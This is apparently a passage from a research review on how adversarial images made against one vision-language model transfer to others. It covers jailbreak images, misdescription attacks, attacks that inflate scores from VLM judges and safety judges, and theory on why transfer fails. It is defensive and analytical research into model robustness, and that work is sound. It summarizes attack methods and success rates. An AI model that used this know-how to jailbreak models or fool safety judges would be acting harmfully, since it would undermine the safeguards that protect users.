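The threshold for success is especially easy to overlook because the reported rate doesn't show which one a study used. Li and colleagues' rate for AnyAttack on GPT-4o was about five times Jia and colleagues' rate, but Li's team used a threshold of 0.3 and Jia's used 0.5. The two rates therefore aren't directly comparable, though the threshold may not explain the whole gap because the teams ran the attack separately.

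Several measures from research on classifiers avoid a single cutoff. Gu and colleagues describe one called interest class rank, which is a label's position in the victim's ordering of all possible labels. If an attack meant to get a cat picture labelled "fire engine" moves that label from 700th place to third, it counts as a failure under the fooling rate, although it has clearly affected the victim. In an untargeted attack, a cat label that slips to second place and one that drops to 700th count equally toward the fooling rate, but their ranks differ.

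Another measure compares the transferred perturbation with one made directly on the victim:

$$\alpha = \frac{\ell\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta_S)\big)}{\ell\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta_V)\big)}$$

Here f is the victim, and ℓ measures how far its output moves from its output on the original picture x. The perturbation δ_S comes from the surrogate and δ_V from the victim. If the transferred perturbation moves the output by 0.2 and the direct one moves it by 0.8, α is 0.25, so the transferred attack has a quarter of the direct attack's effect. This measure can detect weak transfer that a pass-or-fail rule would count as zero, and it accounts for how easy the victim is to attack. Calculating δ_V requires the victim's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a commercial model.

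α measures only the size of the change, so it is closer to disruption than to delivery. A companion measure that Gu and colleagues describe compares the directions in which the surrogate's and victim's outputs move. They also cite work on classifiers that separates cases where the victim makes the same mistake as the surrogate from cases where it makes a different one. The VLM studies would benefit from this distinction. If a surrogate calls a cat a fire engine and the victim calls it a rug, the error has transferred but the attacker's content has not.

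Different scoring rules can't explain all of the conflict, however. O-Attack's images succeeded only if the model described a specific target, while Dong and colleagues accepted any wrong main object. The stricter rule alone would lower the success rate, yet O-Attack's rates were much higher on most of the commercial models it was tested on. Schaeffer and colleagues used a rating from 1 to 5 that could have registered partial compliance, and their images still had little or no effect on unrelated models.

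### Choosing a baseline

A success rate needs a baseline, and the right one depends on the claim. If the claim is that the perturbation jailbreaks a model, the control should be the same picture without the perturbation, sent with the same requests:

$$\text{effect} = \text{ASR}_{\text{adversarial}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{control}}$$

Subtracting the baseline can considerably lower the measured transfer. In Qi and colleagues' toxicity test, images made to attack MiniGPT-4 had a raw rate of 57.5% on InstructBLIP, which was 23 percentage points above the baseline.

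Schaeffer and colleagues used the image before optimization as a control. But when an attack starts from random noise, that image is not an ordinary picture, so a photograph would be a useful second control.

Baselines matter most for jailbreaks of poorly defended open models, which may comply with many harmful requests even without an adversarial image. They matter less for targeted misdescription, because models rarely describe an unaltered picture of a cat as a fire engine.

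### Judge models

Most recent studies have a language model score the answers, so the result could depend on which model is the judge. In at least one case, the choice made little difference. Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, tested a different kind of jailbreak on GPT-4o and had it judge its own answers. GPT-4o rated the jailbreak successful 82.02% of the time, and Seed 2.0, a ByteDance model, gave a rate of 81.13% for the same answers.

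The two totals differ by only 15 of the 1,680 requests tested. This is good evidence that GPT-4o did not greatly distort the total by judging itself. Cui and colleagues also conclude that the judges agreed about individual answers, but the evidence for that is weaker because disagreements in opposite directions would cancel out. Both judges also followed the same instructions and used the same cutoff of 4 out of 5. Changing the instructions could affect the result far more than changing the judge model, just as the switch from checking for refusal phrases to judging harmfulness did for Qwen-VL-Chat.

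Liu and Lao checked their judge, DeepSeek, by comparing its verdict on each answer with a second set of labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.77 for delivery and 0.64 for disruption, which by convention counts as substantial agreement. The second set of labels came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, although Liu and Lao describe the check as calibration against a human labeller. Two models can make the same errors, so this agreement does not show that a person would have scored the answers the same way.

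The choice of requests can change the success rate much more than the choice of judge. With Seed 2.0 as the judge throughout, Cui and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o succeeded 92.2% of the time in the most vulnerable of 13 request categories and 46.8% in the least vulnerable. Two studies with the same attack, model and judge would therefore report success rates that differ by a factor of about two if one drew its requests mainly from the first category and the other from the second.

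## How similar the attacked and tested models have to be

The choice of models explains some of the conflict that differences in scoring don't, because many of the tested models are closely related to the attacked model. Qi and colleagues, for example, saw roughly twice as much transfer between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP as from either of them to LLaVA. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP have similar vision encoders and the same language model.

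Two VLMs can have several things in common, which are easier to see if the answer is written as a function of the altered picture:

$$\text{answer} = L\big(P(E(x+\delta)),\, q\big)$$

A vision-language model (VLM) passes an image through a vision encoder and a projector to a language model, which also receives the text prompt. Developers often keep the encoder's weights fixed while they train the projector and the language model. If two VLMs use the same fixed encoder, their encoders output identical vectors for the same image, so when an image jailbreaks one model but not the other, the cause must lie in the projector or the language model.

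### Near-identical models

Schaeffer and colleagues found no jailbreak transfer between VLMs that shared only an encoder or a language model, so they tested much more similar models. They used nine Prismatic VLMs with the same CLIP encoder, the same 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and the same random starting values for the projector. One was the reference model, and each of the other eight differed from it in one training detail.

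The researchers made a jailbreak image on the reference model and tested it on the others. Claude 3 Opus again judged how harmful and useful the answers were, and the researchers report its score as a percentage. The image scored about 87.5% on the reference model.

Three of the VLMs were trained on the same LLaVA-1.5 instruction data as the reference model, plus one or two other datasets. The image raised their scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. If the reference model also started near 15%, between a third and three fifths of the attack's effect carried over. The attack clearly transferred, but it lost much of its effect even though the models differed only slightly.

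Another four were later checkpoints, copies saved as training continued on the same data. The reference model had made one pass through the data, and the checkpoints came after 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 passes. Transfer weakened as training went on. After three passes, the score was about 40% with the image and about 30% without an attack. That gap is no wider than the random variation the team saw elsewhere, so it may be noise. Extra data also means more training steps, so gradual drift during training could explain the partial transfer in both tests.

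The remaining VLM was trained in two stages, with the projector learning alone first and then together with the language model. The reference model was trained in one stage, with both learning together from the start. Prismatic's developers had found that the two recipes work equally well, yet the image did not transfer to the two-stage model at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the first stage effectively gives the projector different starting values for the joint training. They take this as strong evidence that how image vectors enter the language model is critical for transfer. That is plausible because both models used the same encoder. But the language models also ended up with different weights, so the experiment can't show whether the projector alone caused the failure. It also involved only one two-stage model.

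They then made images on groups of surrogates. In the largest test, they used eight of the nine VLMs as surrogates and the ninth as the victim. Transfer increased as the group grew from one surrogate to two and then eight, and with eight the victims' scores came close to the maximum. The two-stage model was again the exception, as an image made on the eight related one-stage models did not transfer to it.

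A jailbreak image can therefore transfer almost completely, at least between very similar models. It is less clear that the number of surrogates was the reason, because the group of eight included the models most similar to each victim. When the victim was the checkpoint after 1.5 passes, for instance, the surrogates included the checkpoints just before and just after it. In the main experiments, ensembles of eight models that were not near-copies of the victims produced no transfer, which suggests that similarity matters more than the number of surrogates.

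The researchers call these models "highly similar" but acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of the term. The two-stage result shows that comparing the models' parts is not enough to establish similarity, because by that measure the two-stage model resembles the reference model as closely as the others do.

### Models that share a vision encoder

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Typography Leads Semantic Diversifying*, tested models that were less closely related. They made images on two surrogates, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, both with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, and tested them on 13 other VLMs. (The rates below come from the 2024 preprint. The paper appeared at ACM Multimedia, a computer science conference, in 2025.)

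The attack aimed to make a VLM use one chosen word when asked to describe a photograph. The word was alarming and never appeared in the answers about the unaltered photographs. The attack was end-to-end and used 300 photographs, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 1,000 steps.

They also tested an augmented version that prints random dictionary words on the photograph at each step before computing the gradient. The words serve the same purpose as the random crops in M-Attack, but they also change what the picture appears to be about.

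| Victims | Surrogate | Plain attack | With printed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, four versions | InstructBLIP | 11.6–21.6% | 42.9–64.1% |
| InstructBLIP, two other versions | InstructBLIP | 23.3–26.3% | 57.8–66.1% |
| MiniGPT-4, two versions | InstructBLIP | 6.6–8.6% | 25.6–26.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, two other versions | LLaVA-1.5 | 1.7–2.3% | 10.0–13.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6, three versions | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.7–2.7% | 18.6–25.9% |

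Every victim in the table has the same type of encoder as its surrogate. The first eight use EVA-CLIP, a large relative of CLIP, and the five LLaVA models use a version of CLIP that takes 336-by-336-pixel images. Yet the plain attack made the LLaVA victims produce the word for only two to eight of the 300 photographs, so a shared encoder is not enough for an end-to-end attack to transfer reliably. The jailbreaks on Prismatic models support the same conclusion, though they had a different goal and no limit on the size of the perturbation.

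Sharing a language model does not compensate for other differences between the models. One of the MiniGPT-4 victims uses Vicuna-7B, the same language model as the InstructBLIP surrogate, but the plain attack succeeded on it only 8.6% of the time. The rate was 21.6% on a version of BLIP-2 with a much smaller language model of a different kind.

The projector may explain the gap between the two families. BLIP-2 has a small transformer, called a Q-Former, between its encoder and its language model, and InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both start from BLIP-2's trained Q-Former. The LLaVA models have simpler projectors, trained from scratch for each language model. This explanation fits the failed transfer to the two-stage Prismatic model, but it can't be the whole explanation because MiniGPT-4 also starts from that Q-Former and had the lowest rates in its group.

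The plain attack's low success rates are also partly due to the attack itself. With the same models, printing words on the pictures raised success on the LLaVA victims from at most 2.7% to between 10.0% and 25.9%. How similar the models must be therefore depends on the attack, and a better attack can work between less similar models.

The best augmentation also varied with the victim model. Admix, an older method that blends each photograph with a second one during optimization, succeeded 27.6% to 32.6% of the time on the three LLaVA-1.6 models, more often than the printed words did on each. The printed words did better than Admix on every victim on the InstructBLIP side.

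Cheng and colleagues also tested "unknown" as the target word, imagining that someone might use such an image to protect private information. They used a CLIP-based score to measure how well the VLM's answer still matched the original photograph. For the LLaVA victims, the plain attack lowered the score from about 27 to between 20 and 23, so the images clearly affected models on which the other target word had almost never appeared. However, either "unknown" or a wrong description would lower the score, so this test does not show how often the attacker's word appeared in the answers.

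Some augmentations had opposite effects in the two tests. When the target was the alarming word, randomly resizing and padding the pictures raised the attack's success rate on the smallest BLIP-2 from 21.6% to 49.2%. When the target was "unknown", the same change weakened the attack, raising the score from 17.0 back up to 20.7. An augmentation that improves transfer for one target may therefore not help with another.

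These comparisons cannot show whether transfer requires a shared encoder. Cheng and colleagues also combined the two surrogates, and the printed words then beat the plain ensemble attack on 12 of the 13 victims. But each victim had the same type of encoder as one of the surrogates, so this did not test transfer to an unfamiliar encoder either.

### Attacks across different encoders

Untargeted attacks can transfer between models with different vision encoders. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a preliminary test in which researchers attacked VLMs with images made on a different encoder from the VLM's own. They attacked LLaVA with images made on BLIP's encoder, and BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which use EVA-CLIP, with images made on CLIP. They also measured how well each victim's encoder classified the same images on its own.

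The table gives the relative fall in accuracy under the stronger setting of APGD, an attack that adjusts its step size as it runs. COCO contains photographs of everyday objects, and Food-101 contains photographs of 101 dishes.

| Pictures | Made on | Tested on | Fall for the victim's encoder | Fall for the whole VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | BLIP's encoder | LLaVA | 31% | 29% |
| COCO | CLIP | BLIP-2 | 9% | 8% |
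| COCO | CLIP | InstructBLIP | 9% | 8% |
| Food-101 | BLIP's encoder | LLaVA | 72% | 73% |
| Food-101 | CLIP | BLIP-2 | 57% | 54% |
| Food-101 | CLIP | InstructBLIP | 57% | 52% |

In every row, the two falls are within five points of each other. The paper concludes that the effect of a transferred attack on a VLM follows directly from its effect on the VLM's encoder, and that researchers may be able to study such attacks on the encoder alone.

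Some of these attacks transferred strongly. On Food-101, images made on BLIP's encoder cut LLaVA's accuracy from 31.8% to 8.6%, while images made on LLaVA's own encoder cut it to 2.4%. The transferred attack therefore had about four fifths of the direct attack's effect. On BLIP-2, the share was about three fifths.

Accuracy losses in the encoder and the VLM are less closely linked under other attacks. With the stronger setting of CW, a weaker attack, LLaVA lost 37% of its accuracy on Food-101 but its encoder lost only 20%. The paper's percentages for the weaker setting on COCO are unreliable. For example, it reports 93.54% accuracy after a 9% fall, which would put the original accuracy at about 103%.

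More importantly, the attacks were untargeted. If the encoder makes a picture of noodles look like something else, the language model receives misleading vectors and will probably give a wrong answer whatever its design. The conclusion that studying the encoder is enough is reasonable for recognition errors, but it doesn't hold as a general rule, because jailbreaks failed to transfer even between VLMs with the same encoder.

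### Matching models of like and unlike design

Image-text matching models are simpler to compare because they have no language model writing the answer. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023) found more transfer from ALBEF to TCL, which has the same design as ALBEF, than from ALBEF to CLIP. *Transform to Transfer* (2026) repeats the comparison with newer attacks and a perturbation budget of 8/255, four times the earlier one.

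The table gives success rates on 1,000 images from Flickr30K, again counting how often the right caption no longer ranked first. All the attacks except PGD also change one word of the caption.

| Attack made on ALBEF | TCL | CLIP (transformer) | CLIP (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, image only | 24.3% | 10.7% | 14.1% |
| Co-Attack | 39.5% | 29.8% | 31.3% |
| SGA | 87.9% | 36.7% | 39.6% |
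| LSSA, a more recent method | 96.2% | 53.3% | 56.5% |
| The attack from *Transform to Transfer* | 99.9% | 92.3% | 93.4% |

The larger budget helped mainly on the similar model, so a stronger perturbation does not necessarily overcome a difference in design. SGA's rate on TCL was nearly double that in the 2023 tests, but its rate on the transformer version of CLIP was only about three points higher. PGD shows the same pattern. The figures come from separate studies, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the two kinds of victim model is far too large to dismiss.

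A better attack can apparently transfer even between dissimilar models. The newest method succeeds over 92% of the time on both versions of CLIP, with the same budget as SGA. In the 2023 study, replacing one word of the caption succeeded about 30% of the time on CLIP, so the word change may explain part of the newest method's success but is unlikely to explain all of it.

More of the gap between similar and dissimilar models remains under a stricter criterion, which counts an attack as successful only if the right caption drops out of the top ten. The newest attack succeeded 99.2% of the time on TCL and 78.7% on the transformer version of CLIP, a gap of 20.5 percentage points. SGA's rates were 71.8% and 14.1%, a gap of 57.7 points.

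Transfer also depends on which model is the surrogate. With the convolutional CLIP as the surrogate, the newest attack pushed the right caption out of first place 80.7% of the time on the other CLIP, but only 55.2% on ALBEF and 57.7% on TCL. ALBEF was a much better surrogate for attacking CLIP than this CLIP was for attacking ALBEF. A study that reports only one direction could make the same two models look closely matched or far apart, depending on the direction.

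### Larger and fine-tuned relatives

VLM developers usually release a model in several sizes, and computing gradients on a small one takes an attacker far less compute. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, tested whether adversarial images made on a small model also work on a larger one from the same family. (This is not the Wang team that reran the classifier attacks.) The target models were VLMs used as judges to rate how well a generated picture matches its caption. The attacker wanted a higher rating than the picture deserved.

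Their attack breaks the caption into simple questions about the picture, such as whether it contains a certain object, and raises the probability that the VLM answers "yes". It also pulls the model's internal vectors towards those of pictures with genuinely high ratings. They tested 750 pictures with a budget of 8/255, using six ways of getting a score from the judge. The table gives the gains in points out of 100, and its averages are simple means of the six rows.

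| Scoring method | LLaVA-1.5-7B (surrogate) | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (surrogate) | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore (one yes-or-no question) | 35.6 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 11.4 |
| DSG (many yes-or-no questions) | 10.7 | 6.8 | 14.3 | 5.6 |
| TIFA (many questions, some multiple-choice) | 9.2 | 11.1 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| VIEScore (a direct rating) | 0.7 | 1.4 | 11.2 | 4.6 |
| T2I-CompBench++ (a direct rating) | 4.0 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 6.1 |
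| Fooling (a direct rating) | 3.5 | 2.1 | 13.0 | 3.6 |
| Average | 10.6 | 6.1 | 12.0 | 6.0 |

The larger models gained on every measure, and their average gain was a little more than half that of the small model for LLaVA and half for Qwen. This is good evidence of moderate transfer within a family, including to a model more than four times the surrogate's size. Like Zhao and colleagues' similarity scores, these averages do not show how often the attack succeeded.

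The gains also depend on how much room a score has to rise. Before the attack, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave these pictures a TIFA score of 84.8, and the 13-billion-parameter version gave them 70.8. The larger model's score had almost twice as much room to rise, which may be why it gained more than the surrogate's.

Transfer within a family also depended on the attack. A simpler end-to-end attack, which raises the probability that the VLM writes out the caption, increased the VQAScore rating by 16.8 points on the small LLaVA but only 4.1 on the larger one. It changed each of the three direct ratings on the larger LLaVA by less than one point.

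Adversarial images can also transfer from a public model to models fine-tuned from it. This matters in practice because when a company builds its product on a public VLM, attackers can download the original. Wang's team tested two specialized safety judges, which rate whether a picture is acceptable. PerspectiveVision was trained from LLaVA, and LLaVA-Reward, despite its name, from Qwen2.5-VL. Images made on the corresponding general-purpose models raised the two judges' safety scores for unsafe pictures by 34.1 and 26.9 points.

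PerspectiveVision's result may depend more on its encoder than on the rest of the model. An adaptation of Zhao and colleagues' attack, which targets an encoder's vectors for a piece of text, raised PerspectiveVision's score by 25.6 points but LLaVA-Reward's by only 2.6. This suggests that knowing the encoder can be enough to attack some fine-tuned models but is far from enough for others.

The effect almost vanished outside the Qwen family. Images made on Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised GPT-5's ratings by 0.02, 0.22 and 0.70 points on the three direct scoring methods. These gains are too small to be good evidence of any transfer, because random noise alone had raised one of the ratings from the larger Qwen model by 0.78 points. Wang, Pang and colleagues nevertheless describe the GPT-5 results as robust transfer across architectures.

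Attacks built on open models can still transfer to GPT models. Using only CLIP encoders as surrogates, O-Attack changed what GPT-5.4 described, although it had twice the perturbation budget. How similar a commercial model seems to the open models available to an attacker can therefore depend on whether the surrogate is a small end-to-end model or a set of encoders.

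## Why some image attacks carry over and others do not

Nie and colleagues made images that changed what GPT-5.4 described, using only public CLIP encoders as surrogates. Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, made images that jailbroke eight VLMs at once but failed on every VLM outside that group. The images they made with a single surrogate failed even on VLMs that shared the surrogate's encoder.

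Gupta and colleagues offer the most developed explanation. Rylan Schaeffer proposed its central hypothesis, so the explanation comes partly from the team that reported the null result, but it makes predictions that others can check.

### Changing the input and changing the representation

Gupta and colleagues distinguish data-space attacks, which change a network's input, from representation-space attacks, which change an intermediate vector that the network computes from that input. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer but representation-space attacks usually can't.

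The argument starts with a network that turns an input x into a vector φ(x) of H numbers and multiplies it by a set of weights w, the readout, to get one output. A second network computes the same function but stores its vectors differently, and an invertible matrix Q relates the two:

$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{T}w$$

The Q in the second readout cancels the inverse in the second set of vectors, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore harms both equally. If the attacker instead adds δ directly to the vectors, the first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ). The two changes are equal for every δ only if

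$$w^{T}Q = w^{T}$$

Suppose H is 2, so each network represents a picture with two numbers. The first network records how cat-like the picture is in its first number and how red it is in its second, and its readout uses only the first. The second network stores the same two facts in the opposite order, and its readout ignores redness too. If an attacker directly lowers the first number in both networks, the first network stops detecting the cat, but the second still detects it because only its redness number has changed. If the attacker instead alters the photograph so that the first network's cat score falls, the second's falls too, wherever each network stores it.

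To see how much harm usually carries over, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection. The strongest attack on the first network pushes its vector along w, and the share of the harm that reaches the second is

$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta, \qquad \mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles, so R is usually close to zero. With H = 4,096, a common vector length in 7-billion-parameter language models, its average size is 1.2%. Half the time R is negative, which means that the attack pushes the second network's output the wrong way.

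The paper describes the harm as falling exponentially with H, but this is true only of the chance of strong transfer. The average size falls as one over the square root of H, so making the vectors four times as long only halves it. For strong transfer, the paper proves that

$$\Pr\big(|R| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(H-1)t^2\big)$$

At H = 4,096, the chance that even a tenth of the harm carries over, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

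The claim about data-space attacks is true by construction, because two networks that compute the same function must react identically to any input. Real networks compute similar functions at best, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that such networks may differ by more than a rotation. The proof does establish that two networks can behave identically without sharing a weakness to changes in their internal vectors.

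### Experiments on classifiers and language models

The first experiment used ten image classifiers that differed only in their random training seed. Gupta and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and looked for a single perturbation that would make the classifiers assign 20 images from one category to another. When they optimized the pixels, the perturbation worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the surrogates, or slightly less well. When they optimized the vectors at an inner layer and added the result to the same layer of another classifier, the success rate fell sharply. Perturbations of the earliest layer they attacked occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' vectors had diverged less by that point. Using up to seven surrogates didn't help.

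These were targeted attacks, and Liu and colleagues had found that the target label almost never transfers from one classifier to another. Gupta's results probably differ because the classifiers were closely related and the perturbations were large. The smallest budget was 0.25, about four times the usual 16/255 if pixels run from 0 to 1. The experiment tests the distinction cleanly, but it is weak evidence of how easily targeted images transfer in general.

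For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts. A soft prompt is a series of vectors, here 80, fed into the model ahead of the request. The vectors don't have to correspond to words, so the optimizer can adjust them freely. The researchers optimized soft prompts to jailbreak one model, the surrogate, and then tried them on independently developed models with the same vector length, where the prompts were overwhelmingly ineffective. Their success on the surrogate also varied a great deal between the five runs, which the paper lists as a limitation.

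Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved 13 sibling models along the way. Many of the prompts worked as well on a sibling as on the surrogate. To compare the models' internal vectors, they ran the same 100 passages of web text through each model. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 for every pair of siblings and below 0.05 for every pair of independent models.

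They also measured centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Nie and colleagues had used to compare encoder layers. If the rows of X and Y hold two models' vectors for the same inputs, after subtracting the averages, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{T}Y\|_F}$$

where the bars denote the overall size of a matrix. Rotating all of one model's vectors leaves the score unchanged. CKA was above 0.99 for siblings, but it ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent models. A pair with a CKA near 0.99 and a cosine similarity below 0.05 arranges the passages in almost the same pattern but points them in different directions. That is very close to the situation in the proof, and soft prompts generally failed between independent models, as the proof predicts.

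The siblings also had nearly the same weights, though, so they were alike in every respect. Their results fit the idea that aligned vectors allow transfer, but general similarity could also explain them.

### Experiments on VLMs

The text attacks on 16 Prismatic VLMs are the weakest part of the case because the researchers supplied no images, so the vision encoders and projectors were not used. Adversarial strings transferred better between VLMs with the same language model, while sharing a vision encoder made little difference. In effect, the researchers tested text attacks on fine-tuned language models, and others had already shown that such attacks can transfer.

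In a second, more informative VLM experiment, Gupta and colleagues gave 100 CIFAR-10 pictures to several VLMs and compared the vectors they produced at three points: after the encoder, after the projector and in the final layer of the language model. After the projector, no two VLMs had similar vectors for the same pictures. By the final layer, VLMs with the same language model had similar vectors again.

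Gupta and colleagues then bypassed the encoder and projector. They directly perturbed the vectors that the projector outputs for an image, optimizing the perturbation to jailbreak the language model. These perturbations transferred to other VLMs when added at the same point. The researchers conclude that the projector normally stops image jailbreaks from transferring. This is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that image jailbreaks failed to transfer to a VLM with a differently trained projector.

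However, this result does not fit well with the paper's own rule. According to the abstract, representation-space attacks transfer when the models' vectors are sufficiently aligned after the projector, but none of the measured pairs was similar there. A better explanation may be that the language models respond similarly to an added vector, even though the projectors map the same picture to different vectors. Transfer would then depend on how the next part of the network uses the vectors, which neither cosine similarity nor CKA measures directly.

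The experiment also doesn't describe a usable attack. An outsider can send a picture to a commercial model but can't add vectors after its projector, and there may be no picture that produces the required vectors.

### A picture is an input too

The most serious objection to this account is that a picture is an input. If two VLMs computed the same function of pictures and text, every altered picture would affect them equally, so the theory, taken literally, predicts that image jailbreaks will transfer. Gupta and colleagues get the opposite prediction by treating text as a VLM's real data and pictures as changes to its internal activity, which they compare to a brain implant. The proof doesn't support this analogy, and the analogy can't be right for all image attacks, because encoder attacks on pictures transfer to many VLMs.

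In VLMs with a separate encoder, an image does act in part like a soft prompt. The image is an ordinary input to the encoder, but the language model receives a series of vectors that need not match any words. Whether an adversarial image is better described as an ordinary input or a soft prompt may depend on what the attack exploits.

An image altered to pass as a fire engine makes the encoder produce roughly the vectors of a fire engine. Every projector has to handle those vectors correctly, because it was trained on ordinary photographs and their descriptions. A jailbreak image can instead rely on vectors that no ordinary photograph produces. One projector happens to turn them into something that makes its language model comply, but another projector, trained from different starting values, will not necessarily do the same, even if it receives the same vectors from the same encoder.

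This revised account explains both why attacks failed to transfer between VLMs with a shared encoder and why targeted misdescription did transfer, but it is still an inference from separate experiments. Gupta and colleagues suggest something similar in an appendix: jailbreaks meant to work with any request may be especially brittle and specific to one VLM. They also list other differences between their attacks and those that transferred, such as whether the attack aims at general toxicity or writes visible text into the picture, and say it is unclear which differences matter.

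Their results also cover only VLMs with a separate encoder and projector. They suggest that a similar reason explains why jailbreaks did not transfer between the early-fusion models in Rando and colleagues' study, but they did not test this.

### Whether independently trained encoders agree

The revised account holds only if different encoders respond to image content in similar ways. Nie and colleagues' CKA comparison gives some evidence that they do. On 1,000 captioned photographs, two CLIP surrogates were similar to the encoders of LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5 across several late layers.

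CKA ignores rotation, which is useful here because an altered picture passes through the victim's own encoder, so the attack never has to supply one encoder's vectors to another. It only needs both encoders to represent the altered picture as more like a fire engine and less like a cat. But Nie and colleagues measured similarity on ordinary photographs, and two encoders can agree on those while responding differently to altered ones.

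Other results show limits to this agreement. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) put different vision encoders, all trained to resist adversarial images, into the same LLaVA design and tested untargeted attacks. The images transferred well among the CLIP-based encoders and between two large encoders from another family, but poorly between the two groups, even though every surrogate used the same language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in almost the same words, so the two papers are best counted as one piece of evidence.

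Some encoders are also poor surrogates. *VEAttack* (2025) reports a test of two encoder attacks on 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16/255, using the encoders of two VLMs, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, as surrogates. Neither attack had much success on other models. The paper suggests that training had specialized each encoder for its own VLM, and supports this with a plot in which each encoder's vectors form a separate cluster.

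The failed transfer is evidence against general agreement between encoders, but the plot is not, because a rotation alone could put two encoders' vectors in separate clusters even if their representations were otherwise identical. CKA would be a better test because rotation doesn't affect it. The results suggest that attacks made with CLIP surrogates succeed partly because many VLM encoders come from CLIP or resemble it.

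Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, compared which parts of a picture different models rely on. (This is not the Zhang, Yi and Sang team that introduced Co-Attack.) For each model, they took the 20% of image patches with the highest importance scores. They then divided the number of patches chosen for both models by the number chosen for at least one. If the patches were chosen at random, this ratio would be about 0.11.

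| Models compared | Overlap of the top 20% of patches |
|---|---|
| SigLIP and the large CLIP | 0.156 |
| SigLIP and a smaller CLIP | 0.095 |
| LLaVA and the large CLIP | 0.112 |
| LLaVA and a caption-guided map | 0.223 |

SigLIP is a Google encoder similar to CLIP. LLaVA's overlap with the large CLIP is no better than chance, although LLaVA's own encoder is a version of that CLIP. The last row shows the results from a tool that traces which patches make CLIP match the picture with its caption. Here the overlap with LLaVA is twice the chance level.

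So models can give similar descriptions of a picture without relying on the same patches. This may be another reason random cropping helps encoder attacks transfer. However, importance scores are an indirect measure, because a patch can have different scores in two models and still affect both in the same way.

### Encoder and end-to-end attacks compared

Zhang and colleagues divide the transfer of an encoder attack into two steps. First, the perturbation has to change the vectors in the victim's encoder. That change then has to pass through the victim's projector and language model and alter the answer.

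They also provide one of the few direct comparisons. The attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 8/255, and the default surrogate was the large CLIP. Schlarmann and Hein published the end-to-end attack in 2023. The simple encoder attack comes from *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*. VT-Attack, also an encoder attack, disrupts the vectors of individual patches. A VLM judged whether each attack had spoiled the victim's caption.

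| Attack | Kind | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and Hein | End-to-end | 28.4% | 26.8% | 23.0% |
| Simple encoder attack | Encoder | 41.8% | 24.2% | 24.6% |
| VT-Attack | Encoder | 46.0% | 31.4% | 31.6% |
| Grounding-Driven Attack | Encoder | 55.4% | 39.0% | 41.2% |

The simple encoder attack did much better than the end-to-end attack only on LLaVA, whose encoder closely matches the surrogate. On the other two victims, the attacks were less than three points apart, and each did better on one model. Encoder attacks therefore have no automatic advantage on unfamiliar encoders, although better-designed ones such as VT-Attack beat the end-to-end attack on all three models. The comparison is loose because the paper's main text does not say which model was used to compute the gradients for the end-to-end attack.

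The figures for Grounding-Driven Attack, Zhang and colleagues' own method, are probably too favourable. The method concentrates the perturbation on the patches that match the caption. Its perturbation limit of 8/255 is an average across the picture, whereas an ordinary attack with that limit can't change any pixel by more than 8/255. With the paper's default settings, a pixel whose relevance score is four times the average can change by about 27/255, and some of the method's lead may come from these larger changes.

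In Dong and colleagues' test on Bard, the other direct comparison, the encoder attack did better than the end-to-end attack. But the encoder attack only had to move the image away from its original content, while the end-to-end attack had to steer the model toward a chosen sentence.

Most of the other evidence has the same problem, because researchers usually used encoder attacks to make models misdescribe images, and end-to-end attacks to jailbreak models or make them produce exact sentences. When both kinds were used only to spoil captions, they had similar results on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. An untargeted end-to-end attack can succeed just by corrupting the encoder's vectors, which may be why it transfers about as well as a simple encoder attack. This suggests that the goal matters at least as much as the kind of attack.

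None of the studies so far varied the attack method and its goal separately. A good test would make encoder and end-to-end images with the same surrogate models and budget, aim each kind at both misdescription and jailbreaks, and try all of them on the same victim models. The encoder jailbreak would be hard to make, as Bailey and colleagues found when they informally tried something similar.

### Too many degrees of freedom

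In their original paper, Schaeffer and colleagues conjectured a different reason: an image gives the optimizer so much freedom that it can always find a solution specific to its surrogates. A GCG string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10<sup>104</sup> possible values, whereas their images, with 512 by 512 pixels and 256 possible values for each of three colours, have about 10<sup>1,900,000</sup>.

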